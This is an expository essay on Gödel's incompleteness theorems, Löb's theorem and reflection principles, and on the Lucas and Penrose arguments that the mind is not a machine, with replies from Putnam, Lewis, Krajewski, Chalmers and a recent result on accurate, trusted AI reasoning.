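# Gödel's theorems, human minds and the limits of trusting one's own reasoning

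## Gödel's and Löb's theorems, and three ways to trust one's own reasoning

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic about what a system of axioms can prove. Kurt Gödel published them in Vienna in 1931. According to the second theorem, no consistent system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved the stronger result that such a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only for sentences S that it already proves. So no such system can prove that everything it proves is true.

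Mathematicians seem to be better off. A mathematician will say that whatever she proves is true, which seems the least she could believe about her own proofs. Yet if her methods of proof amounted to a consistent formal system of the kind Gödel studied, they could not prove that claim. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded that human reasoning is not such a system, and that the mind is therefore not a machine. But she may face the same limit without noticing it, because she has never proved the claim and only believes it or acts as though it were true. Deciding between these views requires exact statements of the theorems and care about what "trust" means.

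### Formal systems, consistency and soundness

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules of inference, together with everything provable from them. A program must be able to decide whether any given list of formulas is a proof in the system.

Two theories matter most here. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and infinitely many axioms of induction, one for each property that its language can express. Under each induction axiom, if 0 has the property and the property always passes from one number to the next, then every number has it. A program can recognise all these axioms by their shape, even though there are infinitely many. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC, is far stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's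 Incompleteness Theorems* describes ZFC as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory is useless because, by elementary logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which for arithmetic means true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness implies consistency, since contradictions are not true. But a consistent theory can be unsound, as a later example from Gödel's theorem shows.

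"Enough arithmetic" is very little arithmetic. The first incompleteness theorem already holds for PA without any induction. The usual proofs of the second theorem and of Löb's theorem need some induction, and *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) works with a fragment of PA that allows induction only for formulas of the simple form "there is a number such that …". PA and ZFC are much stronger than this fragment. A theory of addition without multiplication is weaker than the fragment and is complete, meaning that it settles every question in its language.

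### Proofs as numbers

PA has no vocabulary for sentences or proofs. Gödel, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, solved this by giving every formula a number. He assigned an odd number to each basic sign: 1 to "0", 3 to the sign "S" for "the successor of", 5 to "not", and so on. He turned a string of signs into a single number by using their numbers as exponents on the successive primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The expression "S0", his notation for one, becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and factorising 24 recovers the expression. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way.

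For any theory T of the relevant kind, a computer can check whether the number p codes a proof in T of the formula with code s. The language of arithmetic can express every relation that a computer can check in this way. Adding "there is a p such that" in front gives an arithmetical formula that holds of s exactly when T proves the formula coded by s. The usual shorthand for the resulting arithmetical version of "S is provable in T" is □S. The box always refers to provability in a particular theory, which becomes important below. The arithmetical sentence Con(T), which states that T is consistent, is "not □⊥", where ⊥ is the sentence "0 = 1".

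### The Gödel sentence

The first incompleteness theorem states that every consistent theory T with enough arithmetic has a sentence in its language that T neither proves nor refutes. The second states that such a T does not prove Con(T).

For the first, Gödel constructed the sentence in question. List all the formulas with one free variable as R(1), R(2), R(3) and so on. Now consider this condition on a number n: T does not prove the sentence that results from putting n into R(n). The condition concerns only proofs and substitutions, so arithmetic can express it, and some formula on the list, say R(q), does so. Put q into R(q) and call the resulting sentence G(T), or G for short. By construction G holds just in case T does not prove the sentence that results from putting q into R(q), and that sentence is G. So T proves the equivalence

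G ↔ not □G.

Gödel denied that this was circular. The sentence states that a certain definite formula is unprovable, and that formula only afterwards turns out to be the sentence itself. The diagonal lemma generalizes the construction: for every formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if A holds of the code of D". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into this, since the lemma shows that the two sides are equivalent, not that they have the same meaning. It is a convenient figure of speech to say that G "says of itself" that it is unprovable.

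The argument that T cannot prove G, if T is consistent, is short:

1. Suppose that T proves G.
2. Then some number codes the proof. T can verify this by calculation, so T proves □G.
3. T also proves the equivalence above, and so from G it proves "not □G".
4. T now proves both □G and "not □G", and is inconsistent.

It also follows that G is true if T is consistent. If G were false, some number would code a proof of G, but there is no such number.

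The other half, that T does not refute G, requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. If T refuted G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. This is odd but not an outright contradiction, so Gödel used the stronger assumption to rule it out. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence for which consistency is enough.

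Gödel derived the second theorem from this proof. The four steps above use only elementary reasoning about proofs, which T can carry out in coded form. So T proves "if Con(T), then not □G", and hence "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G and so be inconsistent. Gödel pointed out that the argument is constructive, so anyone who found a proof of Con(T) in T could convert it, step by step, into a contradiction in T.

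This also gives the promised example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) as a new axiom produces no contradiction. But the new axiom is false, because it states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and no number does.

The theorem concerns only derivability inside one particular system, and does not rule out a convincing proof of the system's consistency by other means. A proof of Con(T) inside T would not have been very reassuring anyway. As the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observe, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The real loss was the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of proving strong theories consistent in a much weaker and safer one, because if ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), no part of ZFC can either.

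### Löb's theorem

The step in which T "carries out" the reasoning about its own proofs hides most of the labour, and Gödel only sketched it. Later logicians reduced it to three properties of the box, the derivability conditions:

- D1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3. T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because any proof of A has a code, and T can verify by calculation that it is the code of a proof of A. D2 holds because joining a proof of "if A then B" to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works. D3 is D1 stated as a theorem of T. Its full proof for PA takes about a dozen tedious pages, according to the lecture notes.

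The second incompleteness theorem needs these conditions because it depends on how one writes provability down, as well as on which sentences are provable. Rosser's 1936 argument used a variant in which a sentence counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code refutes it. If T is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable in this sense as in the ordinary sense. Yet T can prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in Rosser's sense. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code n, so a proof of 0 = 1 that met Rosser's condition would need a code no greater than n, and T can rule out those finitely many codes one at a time.

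Löb came to his theorem through a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. What about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability? It might be true and provable, or false and unprovable, and nothing on its face decides between the two. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that H is provable. At a referee's suggestion he published the more general result:

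If T proves □S → S, then T proves S.

For the proof, suppose that T does prove □S → S. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if x is provable in T, then S", gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → S). T then proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → S), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → S)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → S), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □S), from line 3 by D2 again.
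5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □S, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → S, the supposition.
8. □L → S, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. □L, from line 9 by D1.
11. S, from lines 8 and 10.

Löb noticed that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then what it states holds, so if B is true, A is true. Since we supposed that B is true, A is true. This shows that if B is true, then so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is too. Since A could be any sentence, every sentence is true. The paradox relies on the principle that what a true sentence states is the case. T has no corresponding principle that what is provable in T holds, so line 7 of the proof adds the one instance the argument needs.

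Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. Because H is equivalent to □H, T proves □H → H, and so T proves H. Löb's theorem also gives the second incompleteness theorem when S is the contradiction ⊥. Con(T) is "not □⊥", which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. The article *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* starts from a theory T that proves □S → S and adds "not S" as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves "not □S", that is, that T does not prove S. This is equivalent to saying that T plus "not S" is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

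The theorems themselves are not in doubt. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) presents proofs of both incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem that a computer has checked line by line.

Surprisingly, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove "if PA proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even", even though it refutes "7 is even". Since PA proves that 7 is odd, the conditional amounts to the claim that PA does not prove that 7 is even. A theory that fails to prove some sentence is consistent, so PA would be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The article *Löb's theorem* explains why this is disappointing. We trust PA to describe the whole numbers, and PA can express claims about its own proofs, so it would be nice to find among its theorems our own conviction that what it proves is true.

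### Reflection principles

Logicians call statements of this conviction reflection principles. Con(T) is the weakest related claim, since it states only that T does not prove one particular falsehood. The reflection principles proper come in three strengths.

- Local reflection for T is the schema □S → S, with one instance for each sentence S of T's language.
- Uniform reflection allows a number variable. For each formula φ(x) it has the instance "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)".
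- Global reflection is the single sentence "every sentence that T proves is true".

Con(T) is local reflection applied to ⊥. Uniform reflection is stronger than local reflection because a single instance covers infinitely many cases. If T proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on by a separate proof, and one can show that all those proofs exist, then uniform reflection lets one conclude that every number satisfies φ, whereas local reflection gives only the individual cases.

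Global reflection is what people ordinarily mean by soundness, but arithmetic cannot express it about itself, because it needs the word "true". Löb's theorem gives a quick proof of this. Suppose that T could define a predicate for which it proved "S is true if and only if S", for every S. The predicate would satisfy D1, D2 and D3, so Löb's theorem would apply to it, and T would prove every S. Stating global reflection for PA therefore requires a new truth predicate, with axioms to govern it. As the logician Volker Halbach stresses in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026), how much the principle then proves depends heavily on those axioms.

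Halbach's slides also contain a shorter proof of the main negative result that doesn't use Löb's theorem. Suppose that T proves all of its own local reflection. Let G be the Gödel sentence, so that T proves G ↔ not □G. Then T proves □G → not G, and by reflection it also proves □G → G. Together these give not □G. By the equivalence T then proves G, and by D1 it proves □G, so T is inconsistent. Apart from the diagonal lemma, the argument needs only D1 as a condition on the box, which makes it very hard to evade. The second incompleteness theorem fails for Rosser's variant of provability, but this argument still applies because the variant satisfies D1. Löb's theorem needs all three conditions but is stronger, since it shows that a consistent T proves □S → S only when it also proves S.

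None of this makes reflection itself suspect. Every instance of local reflection for PA is true of the whole numbers, as *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) points out, even though some of them can't be proved in PA. Adding them all to PA as axioms gives a stronger theory, which is consistent because its axioms are true. Some familiar theories can be built this way. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is a weak theory that restricts induction to formulas without "for all" or "there is", and many logicians regard it as beyond controversy. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) cites the result that PRA plus uniform reflection for PRA is equivalent to PA. Anyone who works in PA has therefore accepted reflection for a weaker theory, perhaps without knowing it.

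Suppose T′ is T plus local reflection for T. The box in the new axioms refers to provability in T, not in T′, which has more axioms and so more proofs. T′ does not prove reflection for T′. The diagonal technique makes it possible to write down a theory U that includes reflection for itself. Its axioms are those of PA plus □S → S for every S, where the box now means provability in U. U is a definite formal system, but Halbach's argument shows that it is inconsistent.

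Adding reflection from outside is not always safe either. The unsound theory from above, PA plus the negation of Con(PA), proves that PA is inconsistent. Since it contains PA, it also proves its own inconsistency, so adding the statement that it is consistent produces a contradiction. The step from T to T′ is safe for PA because PA is sound, but PA's soundness is what is in question.

### Proved, believed, or acted on

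To trust one's own reasoning can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

One way to trust one's own reasoning is to prove that it is sound. Suppose a bookkeeper learnt at school to add columns of figures by carrying the tens. She later works out that the method cannot go wrong, because ten units are the same amount as one ten and moving them one column to the left changes nothing. She now has a proof that her sums, done correctly, come out right, but it draws on ideas about quantity that are not part of the carrying rule. Soundness proofs for formal theories also draw on ideas from outside the theory, and Halbach writes that he knows of no way to obtain reflection principles without additional resources. The theorems show that a consistent formal system cannot prove reflection for the whole of itself using only its own resources.

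A person can also believe that their reasoning is sound without having a proof. A shopkeeper, for example, is certain that the totals she works out in her head are correct, but has never thought to look for an argument that they are. The philosopher Leon Horsten has defended something like this for mathematics. According to Halbach, Horsten holds that a person can become entitled to believe that a theory is consistent without a proof of its soundness. How far Löb's theorem bears on such a belief depends on how much believing resembles proving.

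One can also simply act on one's conclusions. A boy in a shop adds up three prices and hands over the coins without ever having considered whether his adding is reliable. In formal terms, each time he has a proof of S, he infers S. This differs from accepting in advance that "if I can prove S, then S" for sentences he has not proved and may never prove. A formal system takes the first step trivially, since it can use whatever it has proved in the next proof. Löb's theorem restricts only the conditional. The lack of that conditional becomes a practical difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, for an artificial agent that acts only on what it can prove and has to rely on the conclusions of a reasoner as strong as itself.

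A mathematician who says "whatever I prove is true" goes beyond acting on her proofs by stating a general claim about them. She might be able to prove that claim or might only believe it.

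## Lucas's argument and the premise that people are consistent

A machine that prints the theorems of PA will never print G(PA) if PA is consistent, but a mathematician seems able to follow Gödel's proof and conclude that G(PA) is true. J. R. Lucas used this difference to argue against mechanism, the thesis that some computer program would output exactly the mathematical statements that a human mind could ever establish.

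### The argument as a game

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. One can write these down as rules and axioms of a formal system T, and the statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of T.
2. People can do simple arithmetic, so a machine that models the mind must do it too. T therefore contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem.
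3. T is consistent, because a machine with an inconsistent T could produce any statement whatever, and minds are not like that.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, the machine cannot produce G(T).
5. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(T) is true.
6. So this machine is not an adequate model of the mind. The same reasoning works for any other machine, so no machine is.

A mechanist could respond by adding G(T) to the machine's axioms. Lucas answered that this makes a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence of its own. The mechanist could also build in a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences without end. But a finite rule still generates all of these axioms, so the result is again a formal system with a Gödel sentence. Lucas thought that continuing through the infinite ordinal numbers only repeats the pattern.

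Lucas therefore described the dispute as a game in which the mechanist moves first. The mechanist names a definite machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may then name another machine, and Lucas finds the Gödel sentence for that one. He needs only a sentence for each machine as it is named, not one that defeats every machine, just as every whole number has a greater one although no whole number is greater than all the others.

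Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, traces the argument's first appearance in print to a 1950 paper by Alan Turing, whose mathematical model of a computer supplies the usual definition of "machine" in this debate. Turing was unimpressed by the argument. He wrote that people often get answers wrong too, and that someone who scores a point against one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he wanted to show only that minds and machines differ, and one sentence is enough for that. This answers Turing's remark about beating all machines, but his remark about error is harder to dismiss, because a person who asserts G(T) might be wrong.

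### Putnam's objection

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the central objection before Lucas's paper appeared. Gödel's proof establishes the conditional "if T is consistent, then G(T)", which the machine can prove too. The person can go further and conclude G(T) only by adding the premise that T is consistent.

Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), a retrospective he first read at a conference in 1990, presents the objection as a charge of faulty inference. Lucas had supposedly moved from "I can see that if T is consistent, then G(T) is true" to "if T is consistent, then I can see that G(T) is true". The proof supports only the first statement, because T might be consistent without anyone being able to tell.

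If the machine is PA, it prints the theorems of PA one by one and eventually prints Con(PA) → G(PA). The mathematician accepts this conditional too. To reach G(PA) she needs Con(PA), and she will probably say that she has it, because the axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers. PA cannot express this argument, but ZFC can. So Lucas is right that she produces a statement the machine cannot, and that her mathematical abilities are not just PA.

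The mechanist now names the machine that prints the theorems of ZFC. It prints Con(PA), G(PA) and Con(ZFC) → G(ZFC). To beat this machine, the mathematician needs Con(ZFC), which her argument for Con(PA) does not establish. She may have other reasons to believe Con(ZFC), but if she can state them as axioms, the mechanist can add them to the machine, and she then needs the consistency of an even stronger theory. Knowing how to construct the Gödel sentence does not help her decide at any stage whether the theory is consistent.

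Krajewski uses the example of NF, the philosopher W. V. Quine's set theory, because in 2020 he considered it unknown whether NF was consistent. Any competent logician could have written down NF's Gödel sentence without knowing whether it was true. Logicians did not settle the question by "standing outside the system", which is how Lucas liked to say we see that such sentences are true.

### Lucas's defences

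In his retrospect, Lucas shifts the burden of vouching for the machine's consistency to the mechanist. Anyone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be ready to vouch for it, he argues, since an inconsistent machine is not a plausible candidate. Once the mechanist does so, the person has the missing premise and can infer G(T). If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and is ruled out. If it cannot, then there is a sentence it cannot prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

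This question is no easier than the original one, because T proves G(T) exactly when T is inconsistent. Krajewski adds that no program can list all and only the consistent machines. A mechanist who could always give a correct guarantee would therefore have a power that no machine has, and the argument would assume its own conclusion. Lucas protested that he was asking for a guarantee only in serious cases, and that people do sometimes have consistency proofs, such as Gerhard Gentzen's proof for arithmetic. That is fair, but a mechanist may honestly reply that the human mind is some machine whose consistency nobody has established. Lucas thought that such a mechanist had not done the necessary preparation. Yet mechanism is a claim about what people are, and it could be true even if nobody can answer questions about the machine. Paul Benacerraf similarly concluded in 1967 that people may be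 machines without being able to find out which ones.

It is also odd for Lucas to take the premise on the mechanist's word. If the mechanist told the machine that T is consistent, and the machine could use this as a premise, it would infer G(T) too, because it can already prove that if T is consistent, then G(T). The machine would then be using a premise that goes beyond T, as Lucas does.

His other main defence was that a truly inconsistent mind would assert anything, whereas people are selective in what they assert. He wrote in 1961 that people do contradict themselves, but that they treat their contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them. He compared these lapses to the occasional malfunction of a machine.

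However, a system that can prove everything may take a long time to prove a contradiction. Its shortest proof of one might be longer than anything people have ever written, and its output could look like ordinary arithmetic until then. The logician Gottlob Frege was quite selective in what he asserted while working in a system that turned out to be inconsistent. People also don't infer everything from a contradiction once they notice one. Lucas considered a machine that similarly rejects whichever of two contradictory results has the longer proof. He objected that its rules would then hold only when convenient, which is irrational. That may be a good reason to avoid reasoning this way, but people might do it anyway.

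Lucas conceded that "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing" against a deeply hidden inconsistency. But he argued that a mechanist who accepts that human reason is inconsistent can no longer argue rationally for anything, including mechanism. This seems too strong, because a flaw in a remote part of someone's reasoning need not undermine the rest. Krajewski points out that ordinary mathematics carried on without difficulty when contradictions appeared in set theory over a hundred years ago.

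Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* replies that having to assume something does not make it true. A machine that uses its earlier results in later proofs also relies on its own consistency in much the same sense, without ever stating it. Lucas added that Gödel's second theorem does not stop a mind from asserting its own consistency if the mind is not a machine. This is correct, but he cannot use it against someone who thinks the mind is a machine.

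### Human error and the idealised mathematician

The philosopher Anthony Hutton argued in 1976 that there is some chance that we are inconsistent, so anyone who asserts our consistency is claiming to be infallible. Lucas replied that we can know something if we have good enough reasons for it, even if we might conceivably be wrong. Not everyone claims to know even that PA is consistent. *Martin Davis* (De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, 2025) quotes the logician Davis, himself a mechanist, as saying that he would be extremely sceptical of a proof that PA was inconsistent but would not claim to know that the proof was wrong.

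The difference hardly matters for PA, since almost everyone is highly confident in it. It matters more for a machine that is supposed to match all of a person's mathematical ability. To assert that machine's Gödel sentence, the person would need confidence in every mathematical principle she would ever accept, including those she has not thought of yet.

Mathematicians also change their minds. Krajewski reports Putnam's later view that a program which imitates them must be able to revise its conclusions too, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. Lucas held that any rules for revising one's axioms are still rules, so the Gödel construction works on them as well. But Gödel's theorem requires a consistent set of statements that a program can list, and it is unclear which statements should count as the self-correcting program's theorems. A program can list everything the self-correcting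 program ever asserts, but that list may contain contradictions. The statements it never takes back may be consistent, but perhaps no program can list them, because it is never certain that a statement is final.

Other objections concern the kind of person Lucas had in mind. David Boyer pointed out that anyone's lifetime output is finite, so a machine could store and print it. Lucas answered that his argument concerns what a person could do, not what she has done by the time she dies. David Coder objected that few people understand Gödel's theorem, so Lucas had shown at most that some logicians are not machines. Lucas replied that it is merely more obvious in their case that they are not machines. Daniel Dennett complained that people joke, make slips and talk nonsense rather than go about uttering theorems. Lucas answered that a machine that models a whole person must also model her arithmetic.

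These replies are reasonable, but they require Lucas to compare an ideal machine with an idealised mathematician, who has unlimited time and memory and makes no slips. The evidence that people are consistent comes from real mathematicians, who find errors and correct them. It does not show what would happen to someone who followed her principles for ever, wherever they led. If those principles conflicted, following them would lead to a contradiction even if she made no slips.

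In 1962 C. H. Whiteley tried to turn Lucas's argument against him with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he asserts that he cannot consistently do so. So if he is consistent he cannot assert it, which makes the sentence true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, yet nobody would conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind from the rest of us. The parallel isn't exact, since Gödel's sentence belongs to arithmetic and Whiteley's uses the loose notion of asserting something consistently. Still, the example makes it doubtful that only machines have true sentences they cannot assert.

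### David Lewis's two replies

The philosopher David Lewis thought Lucas's critics had overlooked something correct in the argument. Lewis's *Lucas against Mechanism* (2003), which first appeared in 1969, treats Lucas as defending a new rule of inference. If a set of sentences is the output of some machine, the rule allows one to infer from it the arithmetical sentence stating that the set is consistent. The rule never leads from truth to falsehood, because true sentences do not contradict one another. Lewis uses the name "Lucas arithmetic" for everything that follows from the axioms of PA by ordinary logic and this rule.

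No machine can output exactly Lucas arithmetic. If one did, then by the rule, Lucas arithmetic would contain the sentence stating its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. But it can't be inconsistent if the axioms of PA are true, because then everything in it is true. So if Lucas could produce all of it, he would not be a machine.

Lewis saw no reason to believe that Lucas could recognise every theorem of Lucas arithmetic. The new rule can take infinitely many premises, so some proofs are infinitely long. There is no general mechanical method for checking even the finite proofs, because checking a use of the rule requires deciding whether a given set of sentences is the output of a given machine. A general method for deciding that would also decide whether any given program eventually stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this. Lewis thought Lucas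 was justified in going beyond PA, but Lucas may still be a machine that fails to recognise some of the theorems of Lucas arithmetic.

Lucas responded in 1970 that he needed only one theorem that the machine does not produce, not the whole of Lucas arithmetic. If a machine's output lies within Lucas arithmetic, the sentence stating that the output is consistent is such a theorem. But to recognise it as a theorem, Lucas has to know that the output lies within Lucas arithmetic, or know in some other way that it is consistent. This is the knowledge Putnam had asked about.

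Lucas also insisted that Lewis had ignored the game, in which Lucas speaks only after the mechanist has named a machine. Lewis accepted this setup in *Lucas Against Mechanism II* (1979). If Lucas adds a Gödel sentence when someone accuses him of being machine M, his output depends on the accusation. If he is M, then M's output depends on it too, so it matters which output the added sentence describes.

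Suppose the sentence describes M's output before the accusation. Then, if Lucas is M and his ordinary arithmetic is true, the sentence is true. But a machine can assert it without contradiction, because the sentence concerns only the smaller, earlier output. Gödel's theorems don't prevent a machine that normally prints the theorems of T from responding to the accusation by adding Con(T).

Suppose instead that the sentence describes the output after the accusation. That output contains the sentence, so if Lucas is M, he has asserted the consistency of a set that includes his own assertion. By Gödel's second theorem, the set is then inconsistent and the sentence is false. Lucas can't defend the sentence by saying that he asserts only truths, because whether this assertion is true is the point at issue. On either reading, Lucas's argument doesn't rule out that he is M.

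### Why no general method can work

Krajewski turned the complaint about consistency into a theorem about every method of this kind, whether or not it uses Gödel sentences. Number all the machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and let F be a procedure that takes the number of a machine and returns a sentence of arithmetic. He makes three assumptions about F:

- A program can carry out F, though F may give no answer for some numbers.
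- F gives an answer for every machine whose output is consistent.
- For each of those machines, the answer is a sentence that the machine does not produce.

F's answers need not be true, and F may do anything when the machine is inconsistent. Even so, Krajewski proves that the set of all F's answers is inconsistent.

To prove this, suppose the set of F's answers is consistent. Since a program can carry out F, some machine Mₖ outputs exactly this set. Its output is consistent, so F gives an answer for k, and that answer is a sentence Mₖ does not produce. But Mₖ produces all of F's answers, including this one. This is a contradiction, so the set is inconsistent.

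This can happen with Lucas's own method. If he answers an inconsistent machine with its Gödel sentence, his answer is false, because the machine proves that sentence. The proof can be verified in elementary arithmetic, so even one such answer contradicts elementary arithmetic.

If we weaken the second assumption and require F to answer only machines whose output is true, the same proof shows that not all of F's answers are true. Cheng (2019) observes in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that, in general, if F outdoes every machine whose output has a certain property, the set of F's answers lacks that property.

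Lucas could reject the assumption that a program can carry out his method. In his retrospect he said he had "got the hang" of a style of argument that no program fully captures. Krajewski replies that this is circular, because the argument was supposed to show that people have abilities no program has. Lucas could instead answer only machines he has good reason to think consistent. He might then never say anything false, but he may be unable to answer the machine that is in fact equivalent to him. The theorem does not show that mechanism is true, and Krajewski does not claim that it does.

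### Accurate and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a result that resembles Lucas's but makes the disputed premise explicit. They consider an AI system that receives problems of some type and either answers or abstains. The system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. A group of people trusts it if they assume it is accurate, whether they have a proof, are relying on its record, or are mistaken. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. According to their theorem, no system has all three properties.

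One of their problems is to decide whether a program stops on every input. In the simplest case, the system, A, always finishes and does not use chance. Their "Gödel program" uses A to decide whether the Gödel program itself always stops. If A answers that it does, the program loops forever. If A gives any other answer or abstains, the program stops at once.

If A answered that the program stops, the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore does not give that answer, and the program stops. The answer that the program fails to stop would also be false, so A has to abstain. People who assume that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program stops.

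For systems that use chance or may run for ever, the Gödel program takes as input a written record of a run of A and checks it step by step. If the record is genuine and ends with the answer that a program P always stops, the Gödel program runs P on P and the same record, then returns a different result from P's. If a genuine record ended with that answer about the Gödel program itself, then the program, given this record, would have to return a result different from its own. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A can never give this answer. The step works only if A is accurate, because after a false answer the program could keep calling itself for ever and return nothing.

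They also prove a version with a time limit, so the effect does not depend on unlimited time. For any number N, if we assume that A is accurate, we can give a short proof that a certain program does not stop within N steps. A has to abstain on this program unless A itself runs for nearly N steps.

Trust supplies the premise that Putnam found missing. Without it, people can prove only that if A is accurate, the Gödel program stops, and nothing prevents A from proving this too. People who trust A assume that it is accurate and conclude that the program stops. By the definition of trust, this assumption may be false, in which case their conclusion may be false too. If A made the same assumption and gave the same answer, the program would loop and the answer would be false. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from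 every AI system.

A person can take the system's place. Ann answers questions about whether processes will stop, and she may decline to answer. A colleague sets up a process that waits for Ann's answer about that same process. If she says within an hour that it will stop, it runs for ever. Otherwise, it stops when the hour is up. If Ann never gives a false answer, she will not say within the hour that the process will stop, so it will stop. Onlookers who assume that she is accurate can say that it will stop, but if Ann says this within the hour, she makes it false, whether or not she is a machine.

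Ann can still think to herself that she will pass and that the process will therefore stop. She will be right, because the process responds only to what she says. But if she were a program, her colleague could make the process depend on her silent conclusions instead. If she then assumed that she was accurate and followed the onlookers' reasoning, she would reach their conclusion and make it false by doing so. The onlookers can reach it without making it false because the process does not depend on what they conclude.

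## Penrose's two arguments and the assumption that we know we are sound

To beat a machine, Lucas needed to know that it was consistent, and he found no general way of knowing this. Roger Penrose tried twice to get round the difficulty. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) groups Penrose's 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* with Lucas's work as a first generation of arguments, and treats a new argument in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) as the second. The older argument does not rule out that the mind is a program whose soundness nobody can recognise. The newer one is meant to rule this out, and it assumes only that mathematicians know they are sound.

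Penrose and Hameroff have also proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The arguments from Gödel's theorem do not depend on this hypothesis.

### No algorithm that we know to be sound

Penrose states Gödel's theorem in terms of computations that never stop. He lists all the computations on a single number as C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. Let A be a program meant to show that computations never stop. Given q and n, A stops only when it has derived the conclusion that C_q(n) never stops. A is sound if these conclusions are always right.

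If we always give A the same number twice, the computation A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is one of the computations on the list, say C_k. Then C_k(k) and A(k, k) are the same computation. If it stopped, A would have concluded that C_k(k) never stops, and A would be wrong. So if A is sound, C_k(k) runs for ever, and A never concludes that it does.

Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow this reasoning and learn something that A cannot establish. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers (1995) agrees with this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. In his reply to nine commentators on *Shadows*, Penrose (1996) noted that none of them had disputed it.

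A mechanist can accept it too, and say that the mind is either an unsound algorithm or a sound one that nobody can recognise as sound. Chalmers did not want to rely on unsoundness. If that were the mechanist's only reply, no sound program could match human arithmetic, and people would grasp Gödel sentences only because their reasoning was flawed. But he saw nothing strange in a sound program that nobody can recognise as sound. Such a program might be as complex as a brain, and there is no reason to expect that anyone could tell it was sound by analysing it.

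Penrose had argued that mathematicians could tell that a formal system capturing their own reasoning was sound, because they would see that its axioms were true and would hardly rely on rules they found "fundamentally dubious". Chalmers answered that a program that simulates a brain need not consist of axioms and rules. Logicians can construct a formal system with the same output, but one of its "rules" may be as complicated as the original program, so a mathematician could rely on it all her life without being able to check that it was valid.

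Chalmers argues that it would not help Penrose if she could learn from neuroscience which program she is, because she would then be relying on observations as well as her own reasoning. There is no contradiction in her being F and learning from outside evidence that F is consistent.

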